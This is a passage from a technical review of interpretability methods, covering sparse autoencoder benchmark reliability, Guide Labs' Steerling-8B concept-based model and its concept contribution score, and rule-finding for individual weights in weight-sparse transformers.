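Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the tests in SAEBench by repeating them, applying them to artificial data with known features, and tracking their scores during training. Two tests of whether ablating latents removes a chosen concept did badly in the audit, and in some settings their scores fell as the dictionary trained. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished between variants of similar dictionaries, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction. Chanin also found that label scores from two single runs must differ by more than about 0.016 for the difference to be more than noise. The difference of 0.02 between fully trained and soft-frozen dictionaries is barely larger.

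The scores of individual latents are much less stable than the averages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 latents repeatedly in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. With a new random draw of example texts, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Stable differences between latents accounted for only 18 percent of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7 percent in the other. So the labeled set depends on the scoring threshold and, near that threshold, on which examples are used for scoring. A selection test should repeat the scoring with fresh examples to check whether the loss gap changes.

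### What interventions on single latents add

Defenders of dictionaries can reply that latents have specific effects on the model's behavior. Hoang and colleagues' ablations did far more damage than ablations of matched random latents, and ablating the name latents in *From Correlation to Cause* affected almost only the prompts that called for those names. Ablating a latent that merely reflected some pattern in the text, and that later layers ignored, wouldn't have these effects.

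A weak effect doesn't necessarily count against a latent either, because other latents may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examines the latents behind a chat model's assistant persona, adds that the model may recover that information at another token.

These are good replies to the claim that latents are meaningless, but they don't establish that latents are the model's units. In the invented example, removing "formal English" would change the model's predictions only on formal English text, even though the model has no such unit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a stricter test. The test is to ablate the latent that matches a known feature and compare the effect on that feature's output with the average effect on all the others. A ratio of the two effects near 1 indicates general damage. The test works in a toy model, where the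 researcher knows the true features, but nobody has a list of the true features of a language model.

There is also a gap between the evidence for a label and the evidence for an effect. Labels come from observing when a latent fires. Guo and colleagues prove that such observations don't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. If an intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activation $H$, its effect on an output $F$, such as the log-probability of an answer, is to a first approximation

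$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how the output responds to a small change to the activations in each direction. Running a model on ordinary text gives $F$ only at the activations that occur, so two models could agree on all of those and still respond differently to a change in a new direction. In experiments on four combinations of model and dictionary, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where ablation had any effect. Predictions based on how the latent's activity varied with the output were right in only 17 to 35 percent of those cases. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the method predicts no effect for a latent that never fires on the last token.

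Label scores are also weak predictors of how well a dictionary works for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change what the model writes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared the two across 90 dictionaries and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30. The correlation vanished when the researchers used only the latents that most affected the model's confidence in its next token.

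### Must there be only one right description?

Paulo and Belrose conclude from their results that a dictionary is a practically useful way to divide up activation space, but they don't expect it to be a complete list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, a dictionary is still useful even though another training run divides the space differently.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that many incompatible explanations of a network can pass the same strict causal tests. It acknowledges the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that someone who thinks a network implements one particular algorithm, and wants to find it, needs evidence that singles it out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that even on the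 pragmatic view, success on a practical test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

The right view seems to depend on what the inventory is for. One good description is enough to steer a model or to flag requests for dangerous information. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify that it will never lie, and missing entries matter for that purpose. If a latent for some kind of deception appeared in only 5 percent of training runs, there would be a 36 percent chance that 20 independent dictionaries all lacked it.

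### Testing whether the labeled latents recur

Training several dictionaries from different random starts could help show whether a selection test's result depends on reproducible features or on how one dictionary happens to divide up the model's activations. The experimenter runs the selection test twice on one of the dictionaries, first keeping all the labeled latents and then keeping only those that recur in most of the other dictionaries. If the loss is about the same in both runs, the model's performance depends mostly on labeled latents that training finds reliably. If the loss is much higher in the second run, much of the performance depended on labeled latents that most of the other dictionaries lack.

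Recurrence is a promising criterion because it detects a failure that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of recurring latents fell sharply, although labels could still score well. Their masking results suggest that restricting the test to recurring latents would reduce the trained GPT-2's performance only slightly, but they didn't select latents by label. Performance could drop more in Llama 3 8B, where far fewer latents recurred.

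Recurrence alone wouldn't solve the example of language and tone, since every run might arrive at the same four combined latents. The experimenter also has to compare effects. If swapping formal English for formal French changes the later layers in the same way as swapping casual English for casual French, the model is probably using language as a separate unit. It also helps to check that matched latents do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether ablating matched latents from two dictionaries has the same effect on the output of DINOv2, a vision model. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, and the paper recommends reporting it alongside the share with similar directions. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that when a latent has no match, a label written for it in one run may not apply to anything in another.

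## Is the gap smaller in models trained to be readable?

In every case so far, researchers first trained a network to predict text, then trained a dictionary to find readable parts in its activations. The alternative is to build named parts into the model and train everything together. Such a model needs no dictionary spliced in, so it has no loss gap of the usual kind. If readability hurts performance, the model will be worse than an ordinary one trained with the same compute, or will need more compute to match it.

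This goes further than adapting a finished model to its dictionary or, as in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025), replacing its feedforward layers with sparser ones. It produces a new model, and understanding that model may teach us little about the ones people already use.

### How Steerling-8B splits its hidden state

In February 2026 the San Francisco startup Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. It builds on concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020. Such a classifier might predict wing color and beak shape from a photo, then predict the bird's species from those two concepts alone. No fixed list of concepts covers everything in ordinary text, so later versions for generative models added a group of unlabeled concepts.

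*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs made its list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, or chunks, each roughly 150 tokens long in ordinary prose. The team then clustered the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as tenant-landlord legal relations, and a smaller model marked which concepts occur in each of the 11 billion chunks of the training text.

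Steerling doesn't write strictly from left to right. It fills in masked tokens in any order within a block of 64, then moves on to the next block. For each token, the last layer produces a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply $h$ by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Steerling first rewrites it as

$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u.$$

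Here $K_i$ is the direction of supervised concept $i$, and $k_i$ is its strength, between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$. $U_j$ and $u_j$ are the corresponding direction and strength for each of the 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no supplied labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a dictionary's error term and is unrelated to the residual stream. For each token, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest supervised concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones.

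The output matrix is linear, so the logit of a token $y$ splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{logit}(y) = s_y + d_y + r_y, \qquad s_y = W_y \cdot \hat k, \quad d_y = W_y \cdot \hat u, \quad r_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon,$$

where $W_y$ is that token's row of the matrix. The supervised concepts supply $s_y$, the discovered ones $d_y$ and the residual $r_y$. But this covers only the last step of the computation. The 32 transformer layers that produce $h$ are as hard to read as any others, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

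### Four training losses

Guide Labs trained the whole model on the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

- The language modeling loss is the cross-entropy on masked tokens, with predictions computed from $\bar h$.
- The concept loss compares the supervised concepts with the annotations.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and $h - \hat k^{\text{GT}}$, where $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is what $\hat k$ would be if it used the annotations. It trains the discovered concepts to pick up whatever the supervised ones leave out.
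- The independence loss penalizes correlations between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, so that the two don't carry the same information.

The annotations apply to chunks, not tokens. The concept loss therefore works with the probability that a concept appears at least once among a chunk's masked tokens,

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

If a concept has a strength of 0.1 at each of 20 masked tokens, this comes to 88 percent. So weak activity across a passage can satisfy the loss without showing which words express the concept.

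The language modeling loss can also cause concept leakage, in which a concept named "sports", for example, comes to carry other information that helps prediction, so its name no longer fully describes it. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted strengths with the annotations during training. It did so every time at first, half the time by the end of the main run, and never by the end of a shorter second phase. This seems to help. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing the annotations out completely during the main run didn't harm predictions, but the rated match between concepts' names and the words they promote stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when half the annotations stayed.

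### Removing the residual

Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the first equation gives $\bar h = h$, so with its residual in place, Steerling makes exactly the predictions it would make if $h$ skipped the concept module and went straight to the output matrix. Adding a dictionary's error term back after splicing has the same effect, so a comparison with the gaps of ordinary dictionaries has to leave the residual out.

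Guide Labs has tried this in two ways, with different results. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a residual from the start. Its loss was clearly higher throughout training than that of a model with a residual. Its HellaSwag accuracy leveled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for the other model, so it kept only a little over half of the above-chance accuracy. They called the penalty large and kept the residual in Steerling.

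Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), instead reports removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model, with only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results may be compatible. Steerling's training randomly dropped out the residual, at a rate of 0.1 and later 0.3, which prepared the model to do without it. A residual also gives the transformer a direct path to the output while the concept networks are still poor, so it might matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions. But multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that shows up in the loss, so the finished model's loss without the residual would be more informative.

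The company's earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), presented the design with no residual, $\bar h = \hat k + \hat u$. It reported that models with and without the concept module had almost overlapping learning curves at three sizes, and called interpretability a "fixed tax". That is hard to reconcile with the later ablation, unless an average over five multiple-choice benchmarks was too coarse to show the damage.

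Even the more favorable result includes all the discovered concepts. A selection test would keep only $\hat k$, the supervised part, and nobody seems to have published one. It would be among the easiest selection tests to run on any model of this size, because the weights are public and only a matrix multiplication follows the concept module. Feeding in $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ alone would be a kind of simulation test, because the annotations come from a separate model that reads only the text.

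### The concept contribution score

In place of such a test, Guide Labs reports a number called concept contribution. It compares the sizes of the supervised, discovered and residual parts of a token's logit,

$$\frac{|s_y| + |d_y|}{|s_y| + |d_y| + |r_y|},$$

and averages the result over predictions on text the model hasn't seen. It was 85.1 percent after the main training run, 87.6 percent after the second phase and 89.3 percent after instruction tuning. It would be easy to read this as the share of the model's performance that named concepts account for, but that would be a mistake for several reasons.

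The most important caveat is that the score's numerator includes the discovered concepts as well as the supervised ones. If the supervised concepts add 1 to a token's logit, the discovered concepts add 8 and the residual adds 1, the score is 90 percent, even though the supervised concepts, the only named ones, supplied a tenth of the logit.

Using absolute values can also inflate the score, because contributions that cancel out still count toward it. If the supervised concepts add 10, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the score is 95 percent, even though the concepts' net effect is only 1, the same as the residual's.

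A logit's size is also a poor guide to a prediction, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the concepts add 9 to every token's logit and the residual adds 1 only to the correct token's, the score for the correct token is again 90 percent, even though only the residual affects the prediction.

In Madsen and colleagues' experiments, the score did not always rise and fall with performance. Training without a residual raises the score to 100 percent by construction, but the resulting model was worse. In another test, they stored the discovered concepts' directions in a compressed form, which confines all of them to a 256-dimensional space. The score fell from about 90 to 80 percent with no loss of capability. During Steerling's main run, the score rose from 62 to 85 percent over a period that included a drop of about a quarter from the model's peak MMLU accuracy.

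*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), a company blog post by an engineer who ran Steerling on a desktop machine, gives the only published figures that separate the supervised concepts from the discovered ones. The supervised concepts accounted for 7 to 18 percent for each token of the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". This is weak evidence because it covers one short sentence and the post doesn't explain how the ratio was calculated.

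A low share would make sense, though, because most of the supervised concepts describe a whole passage, such as its topic or tone. Knowing that a passage is about tenancy law makes "eviction" more likely, but it helps little in choosing between "the" and "a" or getting a date right, so something else has to carry that information. When Morishige strengthened the tenancy concept with a steering weight of 2, a passage about choosing an apartment turned to unpaid rent and evictions, so the concept affects the output in the way its name suggests. At weights of 3 or more, the text collapsed into repetition.

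Many discovered concepts may also be clear enough to name. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and typing errors, and says that thousands like these are easy to find. But these names were written after training, so they need the same tests as the labels on a dictionary's latents. In this respect, most of Steerling's concept module is like a dictionary, although it was trained along with the model.

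The supplied names fit their concepts reasonably well. A judge model rated how well the words each concept promotes match its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs reports that the model scores 96.2 percent at detecting supervised concepts in new text, where chance is 50 percent. The concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored the text and always predicted the average frequency would have a loss of 0.0027 if each chunk had ten concepts and all concepts were equally common.

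### The price in training compute

The cleanest way to measure how much performance a model gives up for readability is to train the same model with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for ordinary left-to-right models and for diffusion models like Steerling, at several sizes and compute budgets. They fitted a power law, $L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$, to the lowest loss at each budget and estimated the loss floor in a separate fit.

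| Model type | Exponent, plain | Exponent, with concepts | Floor, plain | Floor, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 1.86 nats | 1.19 nats |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 2.66 nats | 1.94 nats |

The paper concludes that the module causes a small, fixed shift in how loss falls with compute, and that it doesn't hurt performance more at larger scale. Taken literally, the numbers also imply, very implausibly, that concept models improve faster and have a much lower loss floor, so a sufficiently large one would beat the same model without the module. The paper gives a better explanation for the exponents, which is that the list of concepts has the same length at every size. The module therefore makes up 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but only about 4 percent of Steerling's. This makes the small concept models unusually bad for their compute,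 so the curve looks steeper.

The exponents alone therefore don't reveal the price at 8 billion parameters. The price depends on the distance between the two curves, and small distances matter. With the plain left-to-right exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 1 percent higher needs

$$1.01^{1/0.060} \approx 1.18$$

times the compute to catch up. A loss 5 percent higher would take 2.25 times the compute.

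The comparison also covers a limited range of training compute. In the fits, the plain models used $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations and the concept models $10^{19}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$, so the two overlap over only a factor of ten, although Madsen and colleagues describe the comparison as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Extrapolating the concept models' curve that far predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and Steerling's was 2.72. The error of 0.11 nats is respectable for an extrapolation of this length, but it is larger than the splicing gap of some dictionaries, so the curve can't rule out a penalty of that size.

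Annotating the training text also took compute, though apparently not much. The annotating model has about 0.6 billion parameters. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, one pass over 1.24 trillion tokens takes about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 2 percent of Steerling's training compute.

The figure that Guide Labs emphasizes most is a comparison with other groups' open models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times more compute to train. These are average scores in percent:

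| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction tuning, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base Steerling model scores about 11 percent below the average of its peers, which is good for the compute involved. After instruction tuning, it scores 26 percent below, although the peers went through different kinds of tuning.

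Neither number measures how much performance a model loses by being trained to be readable. Steerling was trained on newer and more carefully filtered text than LLaMA2, which may explain why it does better in that comparison. But a mistake unrelated to concepts hurt Steerling. Its training masked a growing share of the text, and knowledge scores fell once more than half the tokens were hidden. Comparing Steerling with a plain model that has the same data, size and schedule would avoid both problems, but the published comparison of such matched models covers only far smaller training budgets.

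### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling leaves its transformer layers as they are and adds a readable last step. Another approach is to simplify the layers themselves. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained small models while forcing about 99 percent of their weights to zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, instead of the thousands in an ordinary network, so a person can trace by hand, for example, how the model closes a quotation mark.

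For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained an unsolved problem. Sparsity also wastes compute because ordinary AI chips gain little from irregularly scattered zeros. A model whose weights are 99 percent zeros does about 100 multiplications for each one that affects the result. Each nonzero weight may be more useful than an average weight in an ordinary model, which would offset some of this waste.

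Simple circuits for a few chosen tasks don't show how much of the model is understandable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked instead whether one can identify the text on which any single weight matters.

### A written rule for each weight

Their pipeline takes one nonzero weight from a feedforward layer and sets it to zero throughout a sample of text. It finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most and shows them, with eight tokens of context on either side, to a language model. The language model then writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that returns true or false for any position in a text. One rule, for a weight in a model trained on Python code, returns true when the current token is "import" or "from".

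To test a rule $f$, the pipeline zeroes the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Let $L_0$ be the intact model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight zeroed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ holds. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},$$

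where $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold. Recovery should be high and inverse low. The "import" rule has a recovery of 100 percent and an inverse of 0, so the weight seems to do all its work at those two words.

A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule holds on no more than half of all tokens. Without this coverage limit, a rule that always holds would get a perfect score, but the limit is still loose. If a weight affects the loss only at the token where it acts, recovery is the share of the effect that falls where the rule holds, and inverse is the rest. In that case, a rule that covers half the text passes if the average effect is only three times as large there as elsewhere, while a rule that covers 1 percent needs a ratio of about 300.

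The pipeline keeps whichever candidate rule scores best on one sample of text, so some rules will fit that sample by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each rule again on text it wasn't written from. For the strictest figure, the robust rate, a weight counts only if its average score over ten further samples is high enough and reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. They compared the Python model with a sparse and a dense model of the same design that another researcher, Drori, had trained on simple stories, and with the ordinary Pythia-70M:

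| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match these robust rates. The contrast between the two story models is the most convincing result, because they differ mainly in sparsity. The absolute rates are less certain, because the share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules. The order of the four models stayed the same.

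The rules are simple. Most depend on the identity of a single token, and few involve tokens more than two or three positions away. Weights that respond to meaning, or to being inside an open quotation, would fail the test even if a person could describe them in a sentence, so the true rates may be higher. The rules can also reveal detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish, among other things, one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

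We can explain 15 percent of the Python model's nonzero weights, but this rate counts every weight equally, and their individual effects on the loss range from more than 0.001 nats to less than 0.000001. Fifteen percent of the weights could therefore account for most of the summed effect or almost none of it. The explained weights probably account for somewhat more than 15 percent of the model's ability, since about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models had robust rules.

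Counting the zero weights makes the figure even less meaningful, because almost all of the total then consists of weights that do nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call zero weights trivially interpretable and say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters therefore have an explanation. For the Python model, the total is the 99 percent of weights that are zero plus 15 percent of the remaining 1 percent, or 99.15 percent.

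The test also restores only one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model, and it checks only when that weight matters. The rule determines whether the weight is on, but the weight keeps its trained value, much as a latent keeps its true strength in a selection test. Measuring capability would require applying all the rules in a single run, with each weight active only where its rule holds and every weight without a rule set to zero. Only about one in seven of the Python model's nonzero weights have robust rules, so the loss would probably be very high, because few connections would remain for any computation that takes several steps.
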